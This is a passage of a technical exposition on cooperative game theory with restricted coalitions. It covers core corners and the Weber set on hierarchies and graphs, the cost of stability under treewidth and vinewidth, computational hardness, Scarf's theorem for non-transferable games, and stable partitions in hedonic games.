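The feasible coalitions of a strict hierarchy form a convex geometry in which unions are always feasible, so quasi-convexity requires the convexity inequality for every pair of feasible coalitions. When a game satisfies this condition, the marginal vectors are all of the core's corners, not just some of them, as Fujishige and Tomizawa proved in 1983 and Derks and Gilles in 1995.

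The proof uses the coalitions that get exactly their worth at a corner x of the core. If S and T are two such coalitions, then x(S ∪ T) + x(S ∩ T) = v(S) + v(T), and by convexity this is at most v(S ∪ T) + v(S ∩ T). Since x is in the core, S ∪ T and S ∩ T get at least their worths, so they must get exactly their worths. Now take a longest sequence of such coalitions, each inside the next, from the empty set to N. Suppose one step from A to B adds two players i and j. If every coalition that gets exactly its worth contains both or neither, a small payment between i and j in either direction stays in the core, so x is not a corner. Otherwise some such coalition S contains, say, i but not j, and adding (A ∪ S) ∩ B between A and B would make the sequence longer. Each step therefore adds one player, and x is a marginal vector.

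In the core of a game on a hierarchy, payments to players on whom others depend can grow without limit, so the marginal vectors cannot describe the whole core. They describe its bounded part, which is the set of all weighted averages of the core's corners and is generally larger than the bounded core of the previous section. The game is convex exactly when this bounded part equals the Weber set.

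In the example of the farmer and two millers, the farmer earns 1 alone and 4 with either miller, so the game is convex exactly when v(N) ≥ 7. If v(N) is 8, the marginal payoffs for the two possible orders are (1, 3, 4) and (1, 4, 3), which are the two corners of the core. If v(N) is 6, they are (1, 3, 2) and (1, 2, 3), and neither is in the core, whose only corner is (2, 2, 2).

For games on hierarchies that are not convex, Grabisch and Sudhölter (2018), in *On a class of vertices of the core*, proposed another way to find corners. Their method sets the players' payoffs one at a time, starting with someone at the edge of the hierarchy. A player who depends on nobody still in the game gets the lowest payoff the core allows, and a player on whom nobody still depends gets the highest. With v(N) = 6, each miller can get at most 2, which leaves 2 for the farmer. The method finds every corner with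 up to four players but can miss some with five or more. The core of any game on a hierarchy has at most as many corners as there are feasible orders of joining.

### Core payoffs outside the Weber set

Grabisch's survey includes a counterexample by Jean Derks showing that the core does not always lie inside the Weber set. Suppose firms 1 and 2 face a fine. Either firm alone would pay 1, and so would the two together. Player 3 is an accountant who can get the fine cancelled but cannot act without a client, so every coalition except {3} is feasible. Coalitions without the accountant are worth −1, and those with the accountant are worth 0.

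The core is a triangle with corners (0, 0, 0), (−1, 0, 1) and (0, −1, 1), so the accountant's fee can be anything from 0 to 1. In all four possible orders of joining, the accountant arrives after at least one firm and adds 1, so the only marginal vectors are (−1, 0, 1) and (0, −1, 1). The Weber set is the segment between them, where the fee is always 1, and (0, 0, 0) lies outside it. The inequality for convexity holds wherever both the union and the intersection are feasible, so a lack of convexity does not explain why the core is larger than the Weber set.

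This cannot happen when every coalition can form. If a core vector x were outside the Weber set, a plane would separate the two. There would then be numbers c₁, …, cₙ, one per player, for which the weighted sum c₁x₁ + … + cₙxₙ is smaller than the same sum for every marginal vector. Number the players so that c₁ ≥ c₂ ≥ … ≥ cₙ, let them join in that order, and let Bₖ be the group of the first k. The weighted sum for x equals

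(c₁ − c₂)x(B₁) + (c₂ − c₃)x(B₂) + … + (cₙ₋₁ − cₙ)x(Bₙ₋₁) + cₙx(N).

None of the differences is negative. The vector x gives each Bₖ at least its worth, the marginal vector for this order gives each Bₖ exactly its worth, and both vectors divide v(N). The sum for x is therefore at least as large as the sum for the marginal vector, a contradiction.

The argument works only if every order is possible. In Derks's example, the numbers (0, 0, 1) separate (0, 0, 0) from the Weber set, so the argument requires an order that starts with the accountant, who cannot act alone. If the accountant could act alone at a cost of 1, the order 3, 1, 2 would give (1, 0, −1), and (0, 0, 0) would be halfway between that vector and (−1, 0, 1).

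Grabisch's survey states that on hierarchies the bounded part of the core always lies inside the Weber set. The game with two millers and v(N) = 6 is a counterexample, because the farmer gets 2 at the core's only corner and 1 in both marginal vectors. The proof above does establish the weaker result that every core vector can be reached from a vector in the Weber set if players make payments to players they depend on. For example, (2, 2, 2) results from (1, 2.5, 2.5) if each miller pays the farmer 0.5. If a core vector x could not be reached in this way, a plane would separate it from all the vectors that can. This plane must give nobody a larger number than the players they depend on, so the order the proof needs is feasible.

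A core can extend beyond the Weber set even if every player can act alone. Suppose that on the line 1–2–3 single players are worth 0, {1,2} is worth 1, {2,3} is worth 2 and N is worth 4. The game is quasi-convex, and its four marginal vectors, (0, 1, 3), (1, 0, 3), (2, 0, 2) and (2, 2, 0), are corners of the core. But the core has a fifth corner, (0, 4, 0), where the middle player gets everything. The order 1, 3, 2 would give this vector if {1,3} could form and were worth 0, but players 1 and 3 are not neighbors on the line.

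### Convexity on graphs

Myerson's restricted game gives every coalition a worth, so it defines a marginal vector for every order, including those missing from the game on the graph. On the line, {1,3} is worth 0, and the order 1, 3, 2 produces (0, 4, 0). The restricted game has the same core as the game on the graph, so if it is convex, its marginal vectors over all orders are exactly the corners of that core.

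A graph can destroy convexity, however. Suppose players 1 and 3 together create all the value, so that a coalition is worth 1 if it contains both and 0 otherwise. This game is convex if all coalitions can form. Now put the players on the cycle 1–2–3–4–1. The coalitions {1,2,3} and {1,3,4} are connected and still worth 1 each, but {1,3} is disconnected and worth 0 in the restricted game. Convexity would require

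r(N) + r({1,3}) ≥ r({1,2,3}) + r({1,3,4}),

which here means 1 + 0 ≥ 1 + 1. The core is still non-empty but, as in the supply chain with two distributors, it gives nothing to the go-betweens, players 2 and 4. The Myerson value, (5/12, 1/12, 5/12, 1/12), is therefore not in it.

Van den Nouweland and Borm (1991), in *On the Convexity of Communication Games*, proved that the restricted game of every convex game is convex if the graph is cycle-complete, meaning that all players on any cycle are directly linked. The Myerson value is then in the core. To see why the restricted game is convex, we can compare player i joining a group S with i joining a larger group T that contains S. By joining S, i connects the pieces of S that contain a neighbour of i. No two of these pieces can lie in the same piece of T, because a path in T between i's neighbours in the two pieces would form a cycle with i.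 Those neighbours would then be directly linked, and so in the same piece of S. So i connects at least as many pieces in T as in S, each at least as large, and by the convexity of the original game adds at least as much value.

They also showed that on every graph that is not cycle-complete, some convex game loses its convexity. In one such game, each coalition is worth one less than its number of members. On the four-player cycle, player 2 then adds 2 to the worth of {1,3} but only 1 to the worth of {1,3,4}.

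For players on a line, a weaker condition is enough. Van den Brink, van der Laan and Vasil'ev (2007), in *Component efficient solutions in line-graph games with applications*, studied such games with uses such as sharing the water of a river. Take any group of two or more consecutive players, let a and b be the players at its two ends, and let M be the group between them, which may be empty. A game is linearly convex if, for every such group,

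v(M ∪ {a, b}) + v(M) ≥ v(M ∪ {a}) + v(M ∪ {b}).

Linear convexity means that a player joining at one end of a group adds at least as much when the group is one player longer at the other end. Grabisch cites this condition as sufficient for a non-empty core, but on a line superadditivity already guarantees that. On a line, linear convexity is also equivalent to quasi-convexity and to convexity of the restricted game, so every corner of the core is a marginal vector of the restricted game.

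With ten players, linear convexity consists of 45 inequalities, compared with 11,520 for convexity on all coalitions. Linear convexity is weaker because it does not depend on what disconnected players could earn together. In the example with the corner (0, 4, 0), if players 1 and 3 were worth 3 together, the game on all coalitions would not be convex, since the worths of {1,3} and {2,3} sum to 5 while those of N and {3} sum to 4. Linear convexity would still hold, because {1,3} cannot form on the line.

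For graphs with arbitrary cycles, one can apply Demange's formula to a spanning tree of the graph. Igarashi and Yamamoto (2012), in *Average Tree Solution and Core for Cooperative Games with Graph Structure*, used trees that follow links as far as possible before turning back. They proved that the resulting payoffs are in the core if connected coalitions S and T satisfy the inequality, with S ∩ T counted as the sum of its connected pieces, whenever three conditions hold:

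- S ∪ T is connected.
- The members of S outside T, or those of T outside S, are connected.
- The players outside S, or those outside T, are connected.

They introduced this condition because they believed that a weaker one, which Herings and colleagues proposed in 2010, was not enough. Their five-player counterexample does not show this. Its trees use a link between players 3 and 5 that is missing from its list of links, and if that link is added, the game violates the weaker condition too. The worths of {4,5} and {2,3,4} add up to 10, but their union is worth 9 and their common member, player 4, is worth 0.

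## When no stable payoff exists: subsidies, approximation and computation

If the core is empty, no division of v(N) keeps every feasible coalition from leaving, but a sponsor can keep the players together by adding a subsidy that they receive only if they all stay. *The Cost of Stability in Coalitional Games* (Bachrach, Elkind and colleagues, 2009) calls the smallest such subsidy the cost of stability. In the majority game, the payoffs must total at least 3/2 to keep all three pairs from leaving, and the prize is 1, so the cost of stability is 1/2.

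To compare games, *Subsidies, Stability, and Restricted Cooperation in Coalitional Games* (Meir, Rosenschein and Malizia, 2011) instead uses the ratio of the lowest total payoff that satisfies every feasible coalition to the most that the players can earn. That maximum is v(N) unless the players would earn more by splitting up. The ratio is 3/2 in the majority game. Most results about it assume that no coalition has a negative worth and that every player can act alone.

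### How large the subsidy can be

On a ring of k players where any k − 1 neighbours earn as much as all k, the ratio is k/(k − 1), as shown earlier with the balanced collection of those k coalitions. The ratio is higher if shorter stretches of the ring are enough. Suppose any s neighbours out of n can win a prize of 1, so each such stretch must receive at least 1. There are n stretches and each player belongs to s of them, so adding up these constraints gives s·x(N) ≥ n. Paying each player 1/s satisfies them all, so the ratio is n/s. The game is superadditive only if s is more than half of n, which keeps the ratio below 2, but it can come close: with 101 players and s = 51, it is 1.98.

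Bachrach and colleagues found that the total payoff needed for stability is also n/s in a committee where any s of the n members can win, whether or not they sit together. With 101 members, the ring allows only 101 of the committee's roughly 10²⁹ coalitions of 51, but the sponsor must pay the same subsidy.

The ratio can exceed 2 if the winning coalitions are small and still overlap. Number seven players from 1 to 7 and let a coalition win a prize of 1 if it contains one of these lines:

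{1,2,3}, {1,4,5}, {1,6,7}, {2,4,6}, {2,5,7}, {3,4,7}, {3,5,6}.

This is the Fano plane, the smallest projective plane. Any two lines share exactly one player, so two disjoint coalitions can never both win, and the game is superadditive. Each player is on three lines, so adding up the seven lines' demands gives 3x(N) ≥ 7. Paying each player 1/3 meets every demand, so the lowest total is 7/3, and the sponsor has to add 4/3 to the prize of 1.

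For every prime number q, there is a projective plane with q² + q + 1 players and q + 1 players on each line. The same calculation gives a ratio of q + 1/(q + 1), or 7.125 for 57 players. This is close to the largest possible ratio, because Bachrach and colleagues proved that the ratio in a superadditive game with n players is at most √n.

The proof starts from a balanced collection with the highest weighted total worth. If two of its coalitions are disjoint, moving weight from both to their union does not lower the total, so we can assume that every two coalitions overlap. No coalition is worth more than v(N), so the total is at most v(N) times the sum of the weights. If some coalition S has at most √n members, every coalition in the collection contains a member of S. The weights of the coalitions containing any given player sum to 1, so all the weights together sum to at most √n. If every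 coalition has more than √n members, the weights sum to less than √n, because the sum of weight times size over the collection is n.

The bound also holds for any feasible family in which every player can act alone, with p(N) in place of v(N), since the partitioning game is superadditive and has the same lowest stable total. If the game is superadditive and a coalition's worth depends only on its size, a total of 2v(N) is always enough for stability. Suppose everyone gets 2v(N)/n. If at most k separate coalitions of a given size fit into N, each is worth at most v(N)/k. Each has more than n/(k + 1) members, so it gets more than 2v(N)/(k + 1), which is at least v(N)/k.

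Sometimes the cheapest subsidy goes partly to outsiders. Suppose a sponsor only wants players 1 and 2 in the majority game to stay together. If player 3 gets nothing, they will accept any small share to work with either of the others. Players 1 and 2 then each need 1 to stay, so the sponsor must add 1 to their prize. It is cheaper to pay 1/2 to player 3, because players 1 and 2 can then split their prize equally and no pair can do better.

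Bousquet, Li and Vetta (2015), in *Coalition Games on Interaction Graphs*, relate the subsidy to working hours. In the majority game, each player could spend half the day on a project with each of the other two. If partners can work at different times, the three half-day projects earn 3/2 in total. If they have to meet, only one pair can work at any moment, so the day yields 1 and the subsidy covers the remaining 1/2.

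A sponsor is unnecessary if leaving is costly enough. An equal split of the majority prize gives each pair 2/3, so no pair gains by leaving if leaving costs it at least 1/3. In general, dividing the sponsor's payoffs by the ratio of their total to v(N) gives a division of v(N) under which no coalition can multiply its total by more than that ratio by leaving. An upper limit on the subsidy therefore also limits how costly leaving must be to prevent it.

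### Graphs that are almost trees

Every superadditive game on a tree has a stable payoff, so one might expect a graph that is nearly a tree to need only a small subsidy. Treewidth measures how close a graph is to a tree. A tree decomposition places the players in groups, called bags, and arranges the bags in a tree so that linked players share at least one bag and the bags containing any given player form a connected part of the tree. The treewidth is one less than the size of the largest bag, in a decomposition that makes the largest bag as small as possible. For example, a ring of five players can be decomposed into the bags {1,2,3}, {1,3,4} and {1,4,5}, arranged in a row. Trees have treewidth 1, rings have treewidth 2, and a graph linking all n players to one another has treewidth n − 1.

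Meir, Zick and colleagues (2013) proved in *Bounding the Cost of Stability in Games over Interaction Networks* that, on a graph of treewidth k, the lowest total payoff that makes the game stable is at most k + 1 times the value of the best partition of the players. The game need not be superadditive, because the total is compared with the value of the best partition rather than with the value of the grand coalition.

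*Bounding the Cost of Stability in Games with Restricted Interaction*, an earlier version by Meir, Zick and colleagues, gives a short proof for superadditive games with worths of 0 and 1. The bags that contain a member of a connected coalition form a connected part of the tree, because linked members share a bag. Any two winning coalitions overlap, so their parts of the tree also overlap. When every two connected parts of a tree overlap, all of them share a bag. That bag has at most k + 1 players and contains a member of every winning coalition, so paying each of its players 1 is enough.

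If several disjoint coalitions can win, the sponsor works from the leaves of the tree towards a chosen root. Whenever the players in the bags reached so far include a winning coalition, the sponsor pays 1 to everyone in the current bag, then removes the players in that bag and in the bags whose path to the root passes through it. Each round of payments totals at most k + 1 and corresponds to a winning coalition that is disjoint from the earlier ones.

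When worths can differ from 0 and 1, the sponsor pays in rounds. In each round, it finds the smallest positive worth, ε, and treats every coalition with a positive worth as winning. It pays ε where the procedure above would pay 1, then reduces each coalition's worth by what its members received. Each round fully covers at least one more coalition's worth, so the process ends. Meir and colleagues showed by induction that the total payments are at most k + 1 times the original worth of the best partition.

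The bound is tight for every k ≥ 2. For k = 2, take three hubs with no direct links between them. Each pair of hubs has seven go-betweens, who are linked to both hubs and are the points of a Fano plane. A coalition wins a prize of 1 if it contains a hub and one line of go-betweens from each of that hub's two groups. Two winning coalitions with the same hub overlap at that hub. Two with different hubs each contain a line from the group between those hubs, and any two lines of a Fano plane meet, so these coalitions also overlap. The 24 players can therefore win only one prize.

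Each of a hub's 49 winning coalitions gets a weight of 1/49. A go-between is on three of the seven lines in their group and works with two hubs, so the weights of their winning coalitions sum to 6/7, and the coalition containing only them gets the remaining 1/7. The weighted total worth is 3. Paying each hub 1 satisfies every coalition and also totals 3, so the ratio is exactly 3. The worst ratio therefore rises from 1 to 3 when the treewidth goes from 1 to 2.

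Rings also have treewidth 2, but their ratio never exceeds 2. Meir and colleagues proved that if the bags can be arranged in a row, the ratio is at most one less than the size of the largest bag. This bound is also tight for some graphs.

Unlike a limit on treewidth, a limit on the number of links per player does not bound the ratio. Meir, Rosenschein and Malizia had suggested in 2011 that the ratio never exceeds the largest number of links any player has. The 2013 paper refuted this with graphs in which no player has more than six links and the ratio is arbitrarily large. A grid that Bousquet and colleagues used for another purpose shows the same with at most four links per player. Place k² players in k rows and k columns, link each to their immediate neighbours, and let a coalition be worth 1 if it contains all of row i and column i for some i, and 0 otherwise. Any two of these crosses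 share a player, so only one can form at a time and the players can earn at most 1 in total. Each player belongs to at most two crosses, so giving each of the k crosses a weight of 1/2 shows that a stable payoff must total at least k/2. Paying 1/(2k − 2) to every player off the diagonal is stable and totals exactly k/2, so the ratio is k/2.

### A sharper measure than treewidth

Bousquet and colleagues relaxed the definition of a tree decomposition to get a vine decomposition, in which linked players can either share a bag or belong to neighbouring bags. The members of a connected coalition still occupy a connected part of the tree, so the proof with the common bag still works. The ratio is therefore at most the size of the largest bag. They call the smallest such size, over all vine decompositions, the vinewidth.

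Each player in a tree can have their own bag, so trees have vinewidth 1. The theorem that superadditive games on trees have stable payoffs is therefore a special case of the vinewidth bound. The bound of treewidth plus one only guarantees a ratio of at most 2 on a tree. The table compares the bounds for superadditive games.

| Graph | Treewidth plus one | Vinewidth | Worst ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
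| Tree | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Ring of 101 players | 3 | 2 | Between 1.98 and 2 |
| Grid of 10 by 10 players | 11 | 10 | Between 5 and 10 |
| 100 players, all linked | 100 | 50 | Between 7.1 and 10 |

If the sponsor can only pay in whole units, the vinewidth of a graph is exactly the highest ratio, over all games on that graph, of the total payment needed for stability to the most the players can earn. Bousquet and colleagues showed that every graph of vinewidth t has a collection of connected coalitions, called a thicket, in which any two coalitions overlap and no group of fewer than t players includes a member of each. If each of these coalitions can win a prize of 1, only one can win at a time because they overlap, but at least one member of each must receive a whole unit, which takes t units in total.

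When money is divisible, the worst ratio on a graph of vinewidth t lies between c·t^δ and t, for positive constants c and δ that are the same for all graphs. The lower bound uses a theorem by Chekuri and Chuzhoy, which implies that every graph of large treewidth contains a large grid-like pattern of connected groups on which the game with the crosses can be played. The subsidy therefore stays within a fixed multiple of v(N) for a class of graphs exactly when their treewidth stays below some fixed limit.

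The exponent δ cannot exceed 1/2, because when all players are linked, the ratio grows like √n while the vinewidth grows like n/2. Bousquet and colleagues left the best exponent open.

### Large populations

In a large population of students, compensating the one left without a roommate costs each of the others very little. If the number of students n is odd and any two can share a room and gain 1, they can form at most (n − 1)/2 pairs and so earn at most (n − 1)/2. Paying everyone 1/2 satisfies all pairs and requires a total of n/2. No lower total is enough, because giving each possible pair a weight of 1/(n − 1) produces a balanced collection worth n/2. The total required therefore exceeds what the students can earn by 1/2 for every odd n.

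If each pair sharing a room gains one euro, the shortfall for 101 students is about half a cent each. Without a sponsor, they can divide their 50 euros equally. Two students who left to share a room would gain about a cent between them, so the division is stable if changing rooms costs each of them half a cent. An approximate core consists of the payoff vectors that no coalition can improve on by more than a small amount per member.

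Kaneko and Wooders showed that such payoff vectors exist in large games with few types of players and small coalitions. A rounding argument shows why these two conditions are enough. With two types and coalitions of at most three members, there are nine possible compositions, such as two players of the first type and one of the second. In a best balanced collection, the weights of all the coalitions with the same composition add up to the number of such coalitions the players would form if fractions were possible. Rounding each of these nine sums down to a whole number gives coalitions that the players can form, since players of the same type are interchangeable. The loss is less than nine times the worth of the most valuable small coalition, however many players there are.

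Both conditions are necessary. Suppose 300 students form 100 groups of three friends and will only share a room within their group. Coalitions are small, but there are 100 types of student. Each group plays its own majority game and falls short by 1/2, so the total shortfall is 50, or 1/6 per student. Adding more groups does not reduce the shortfall per student. Now suppose instead that all players are identical but coalitions are large, with any 51 of 101 people able to claim a prize of 101 euros. The lowest total is then about 200 euros, and the shortfall is 98 cents per person.

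### What is easy and hard to compute

Finding the lowest total payoff that satisfies every feasible coalition is a linear programme with one inequality for each of those coalitions. Thirty players on a line have 465 connected coalitions and thirty on a ring have 871, so a solver can handle both easily. A star with 30 players has about 537 million, about half as many as when every coalition can form.

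Listing hundreds of millions of worths is impractical, so complexity results usually concern games with a short description from which one can calculate the worth of any coalition. *Characteristic function games with restricted agent interactions* (Greco, 2016) studies stability in such games on lines, cycles, trees, graphs of bounded treewidth and complete graphs.

On a tree, finding one stable payoff in a superadditive game is easy, because Demange's formula needs only the worths of n teams. Checking whether a proposed payoff is stable can be much harder. Suppose a haulier is linked to four customers with orders of 3, 3, 4 and 6 tonnes. The haulier and some of the customers can earn 1 if those customers' orders add up to at least 8 tonnes, half of the total. All five earn 16/9, and every other coalition earns nothing. Giving the full 16/9 to the haulier is stable, because nobody can earn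 anything without the haulier.

If the customers ask for a ninth of a euro per tonne and leave the haulier nothing, a coalition with 9 or more tonnes gets at least 1 and has no reason to leave. Only a coalition with exactly 8 tonnes would object, but no selection of these orders adds up to 8. If the orders were 2, 3, 5 and 6 tonnes, the customers with 3 and 5 would leave with the haulier. In general, checking the proposal means deciding whether some of the numbers on a list add up to exactly half the total. This is the partition problem, which is NP-complete, so no known method solves every long list in a reasonable time. Bachrach and colleagues used the same construction for voting games without a graph.

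With a second haulier linked to the same customers, the graph has treewidth 2, and even deciding whether a stable payoff exists is hard. Suppose either haulier can earn €1 with at least 8 tonnes of orders, and the grand coalition still earns €16/9. If the orders divide into two sets of 8 tonnes, the hauliers can take one set each and earn €2 in total, so the core is empty. Otherwise, a payoff of a ninth of a euro per tonne is stable. Deciding whether a stable payoff exists therefore solves the partition problem.

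A small treewidth limits the subsidy needed for stability. Many problems that are hard on general graphs also become easy when the treewidth is small, but Meir and colleagues remark that finding the lowest stable total payoff remains hard even at treewidth 2.

The difficulty comes from coalitions whose worth depends on all their members together. *Cooperative Games with Overlapping Coalitions* (2014) studies games in which players divide their resources among several projects. If each project involves at most two players, the paper's algorithms for trees extend to other graphs, with a running time that depends on the treewidth.

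According to *Cooperative games and multiagent systems* (Airiau, 2013), when every coalition can form, checking whether a payoff vector is in the core is NP-hard, and so is deciding whether the core is empty, even in superadditive games.

A solver can still avoid most of the inequalities. It starts with a few coalitions and computes the payoffs with the smallest total that satisfy them. It then finds the coalition with the largest shortfall, adds its inequality and repeats. Bachrach and colleagues proved that if one can quickly find the largest shortfall for any payoff vector, one can also quickly compute the cost of stability.

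The paper's main example is voting, where a coalition wins a prize of 1 if its members' votes reach a quota. Suppose 50 states have 1,000 votes between them. An algorithm can add the states one at a time, keeping a table that lists, for each number of votes, the lowest total payoff of any group of states with exactly that many votes. This takes about 50,000 steps instead of a search through 10¹⁵ coalitions. When the numbers of votes are very large, the table becomes too long and the problem is hard again, but another of the paper's algorithms approximates the cost of stability to within any chosen percentage.

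A simple rule pays each voter their votes divided by the quota, up to 1. Its total is at most twice the lowest total that gives stability. With two parties of 9 votes each and a quota of 10, it pays each party 0.9, or 1.8 in total, although 1 would be enough because neither party can win alone.

### Recent algorithms

In many applications, calculating even one coalition's worth requires solving an optimisation problem. Suppose three towns each have a budget of 1, and a sports hall costs 2 to build and is worth 1. Any two towns can afford one hall, and all three together can still afford only one, so this is the majority game and its core is empty. If the towns could build half a hall, the three together would earn 3/2, and giving each 1/2 would be stable. Owen showed in 1975 that when projects are divisible in this way, pricing the pooled resources always produces a stable payoff. His argument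 does not work for indivisible projects.

In *Cooperative Integer Programming Games*, Lee, Hildebrand and Büyüktahtakın (2026) look for the most valuable way to divide such players into groups that are stable internally. Only coalitions within a single group can object, so players from different groups might still gain by cooperating. This requirement is weaker than the core for a coalition structure, which lets any coalition object. Their method calculates a coalition's worth only when the search needs it. It found provably best divisions for up to 16 players. With 30 players, it came within 1% of an upper limit on the best value after calculating the worths of 766 of about a billion coalitions.

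Camacho, Gonçalves-Dosantos and Sánchez-Soriano (2025), in *A Linear Programming Approach to Estimate the Core in Cooperative Games*, estimate the whole core instead of finding a single payoff vector. They choose random weights for the players and find the core vector with the highest weighted sum of payoffs, which is a corner of the core. After many repetitions, the weighted averages of these corners fill most of the core. Every vector in the estimate is stable, but the estimate may leave out stable vectors near the edge.

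Each repetition solves a linear programme with one inequality per coalition, so the method takes much less computation if only a few coalitions can form. But it relies on the core being bounded. In a hierarchy, the weighted sum has no maximum for some weights, so the method would first need one of the repairs described earlier.

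## Stability when payoffs cannot be transferred

So far the members of a coalition could divide its worth as they pleased, because money moved between them without loss. But friends who share a flat usually cannot pay each other for good company, and even when people can pay each other, the transfer may cost money. *On Scarf's Theorem for Generalized Cooperative Games* (Bludov and Musin, 2025) mentions two people who work together when only one of them can receive the pay. If the bank charges a fee on every transfer to the other, the total they keep depends on how they split it, so no single number v(S) describes what they can achieve.

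A non-transferable utility (NTU) game gives each feasible coalition S a set V(S) of payoff combinations that its members can reach. If they can reach one combination, they can reach any other that gives no member more. S blocks a payoff vector x if V(S) contains a combination that gives every member more than x does. The core consists of the vectors in V(N) that no feasible coalition blocks. Games with money are the special case in which V(S) contains every combination whose sum is at most v(S).

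### Scarf's theorem

In 1967, Herbert Scarf extended the test for a non-empty core to NTU games by proving that every balanced NTU game has a non-empty core. An NTU game is balanced if N can reach every payoff vector x for which there is a balanced collection whose coalitions can each reach their own members' part of x. When payoffs can be transferred, this condition is equivalent to the earlier test.

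Shapley's proof of the theorem starts from a list of differences between the players' payoffs, for example that player 1 gets 2 more than player 2 and 5 more than player 3. It keeps these differences fixed and raises everyone's payoff equally until no coalition could achieve a further rise for its members. No coalition can then block, and at least one can still achieve its members' payoffs. The proof labels the list of differences with all such coalitions.

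If a list favours one player heavily enough, no coalition on its label contains that player. This is because payoffs stop rising only when even the worst-off player has what they could get alone, and by then the favoured player has more than any coalition could provide. The KKMS theorem, a topological result that Shapley proved, then implies that some list's label includes every coalition in a balanced collection. Each of these coalitions can reach its part of the corresponding payoff vector, so in a balanced game N can reach the whole vector. No coalition can block it, so it is in the core. Scarf's own proof used an algorithm that finds such a payoff vector in finitely many steps.

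The theorem also covers a restricted family of coalitions if every player can act alone. We can assign each missing coalition only the payoffs its members can get by themselves, so it blocks an outcome only if one of its members could block it alone. In a balanced collection, we can replace a missing coalition with its individual members, each with the coalition's weight. We therefore only need to check balanced collections of feasible coalitions.

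The proof uses balancedness only in the last step. Even without balancedness, there is a payoff vector that no coalition can block and that every coalition in some balanced collection can reach. Bludov and Musin call the set of these vectors the fractional core. In the majority game it contains (1/2, 1/2, 1/2), which the players reach if each of the three pairs works together half the time.

Unlike the test for games with money, Scarf's condition is not necessary for a nonempty core. Suppose any two of three students can share a room, sharing is worth 1 to each occupant, being alone is worth 0, and nobody can pay anybody. Each pair can reach its part of (1, 1, 1), but all three students cannot reach it together because one is always left out, so the game is not balanced. Yet (1, 1, 0) is in its core, since student 3 can offer the others only the 1 they already have. If payments were possible,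 student 3 would give up part of the 1 gained from sharing to win a roommate, and the game would become the majority game with a prize of 2, whose core is empty.

Louis Billera generalized the condition in 1970 by letting the members of a coalition have different weights, but his version was still sufficient but not necessary for a non-empty core. *A necessary and sufficient condition for non-emptiness of the core* (Predtetchinski and Herings, 2003) extended it to a condition that is also necessary.

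Bludov and Musin generalised the theorem in another direction by replacing coalitions with "firms", each of which needs certain amounts of several resources and can reach certain payoffs. A coalition is a firm that needs one unit of each member's time. If the firms are the feasible coalitions of a restricted family, the model's assumptions about resources amount to the two properties that keep a core bounded, so the model excludes hierarchies in which one player depends on another.

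In this wider model, even the fractional core can be empty. For example, suppose two friends go hiking and must end up at the same height, but one cannot climb above 0 and the other can reach 1,000. Any plan that uses both friends' time stays at 0, where the stronger climber would rather go on alone. Bludov and Musin gave a topological condition that rules out such cases, and all ordinary games with at least two players meet it. They applied the model to games in which a coalition can threaten or veto payoffs to outsiders.

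### The same families as with money

Kaneko looked for the families of feasible coalitions that guarantee a non-empty core in games with and without side payments. Suppose every player can act alone and N can reach whatever the players can reach by splitting into feasible coalitions. Then, in both settings, the core is always non-empty exactly when the family is strongly balanced, meaning that every balanced collection of feasible coalitions contains a partition of N. To see that this condition is sufficient, suppose every coalition in some balanced collection can reach its part of a payoff vector x. The coalitions in the partition can then reach x together, so N can too. The game is therefore balanced, and its core is non-empty by Scarf's theorem. The condition is also necessary in both settings, because if the family is not strongly balanced, some game with side payments has an empty core,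 and every game with side payments is also an NTU game.

The guarantees for trees, ranked players and two-sided markets therefore do not depend on money. The counterexample that proves the converse does use money, so it does not settle whether a family without the property could still guarantee stability when players cannot pay each other.

### Players who care only about their group

In a hedonic game, each player ranks the coalitions they could belong to and cares about nothing else. An outcome is a partition of the players into feasible coalitions. A feasible coalition blocks a partition if all its members prefer it to their current coalitions, and a partition is stable if no coalition blocks it.

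Suppose three students can share rooms of two, and each likes being alone least. Student 1 would rather live with 2 than with 3, student 2 would rather live with 3 than with 1, and student 3 would rather live with 1 than with 2. No partition is stable:

- {1,2} and {3}: students 2 and 3 both prefer to live together.
- {2,3} and {1}: students 1 and 3 both prefer to live together.
- {1,3} and {2}: students 1 and 2 both prefer to live together.
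- Everyone alone: any pair blocks.

If {1,3} cannot form, the only stable partition is {2,3} and {1}, because student 1 can live only with student 2, who already has their first choice. As in the majority game, removing one pair replaces endless re-pairing with a single outcome. Even when all pairs are allowed, the fractional core is not empty. With payoffs of 2 for a first choice and 1 for a second, it contains (1, 1, 1), because in every pair one student is with their second choice and so gets only 1.

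The students' cycle extends to any ring of k players, with k at least 3, whose connected coalitions can form. Suppose everyone likes the groups of k − 1 players that include them best and ranks those groups by who is missing. A player's favourite is the group without their next neighbour clockwise, followed by the group without the player after that, and so on. The group without player j is then blocked by the group without the player just before j in the ring. Player j gains by getting in, and the other members gain because the missing player is now one step nearer to them clockwise. Every group of k − 1 is therefore blocked by another, and any partition without such a group is blocked by one of them.

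If a larger graph contains a cycle, we can give the players on the cycle these preferences and let everyone else prefer to be alone. Therefore, when only connected coalitions can form, every hedonic game on a graph has a stable partition if and only if the graph has no cycle. The same condition applies when payoffs can be transferred.

When only pairs can form, a stable matching is guaranteed under the same condition as with transferable payoffs, which is that the graph of possible pairs has no cycle of odd length. Without an odd cycle, the market has two sides and a stable matching exists. If there is an odd cycle, suppose each player on it ranks their clockwise neighbour first and their other neighbour second, ahead of everyone else and of being alone. Because the cycle is odd, any matching leaves at least one player on it without either neighbour as a partner. That player and the one just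 before them would both rather be paired with each other, so no matching is stable.

### Finding a stable partition by construction

David Gale and Lloyd Shapley proved in 1962 that every two-sided market of pairs has a stable matching, using a procedure that involves no payments. Each seller proposes to their favourite buyer, and each buyer keeps the best proposal so far and rejects the rest. Rejected sellers move on to their next choice until no rejected seller has anyone left to ask. Any seller who would prefer a different buyer has already asked that buyer and been rejected for someone the buyer liked more.

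Demange's construction for trees also has a version without money. One player is chosen as the root, and the players then pick coalitions in order from the bottom of the tree up. Each player considers the connected coalitions made up of themselves and players below them, and picks their favourite among those that every other member likes at least as much as the coalition that member picked. Once everyone has picked, the root's coalition forms. The highest remaining players then form theirs, and so on until everyone is in a coalition.

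Everyone likes their final group at least as much as their own pick. Suppose some connected coalition S blocked the result, and let s be its highest member. The other members prefer S to their final groups, and hence to their own picks, so s could have picked S. But s likes their final group at least as much as their pick, so s would not gain from joining S.

With the three students on the line 1–2–3 and student 1 as the root, student 3 can only choose to be alone. Student 2 picks {2,3}, which student 3 accepts. Student 1 would like {1,2}, but student 2 prefers {2,3}, so student 1 stays alone.

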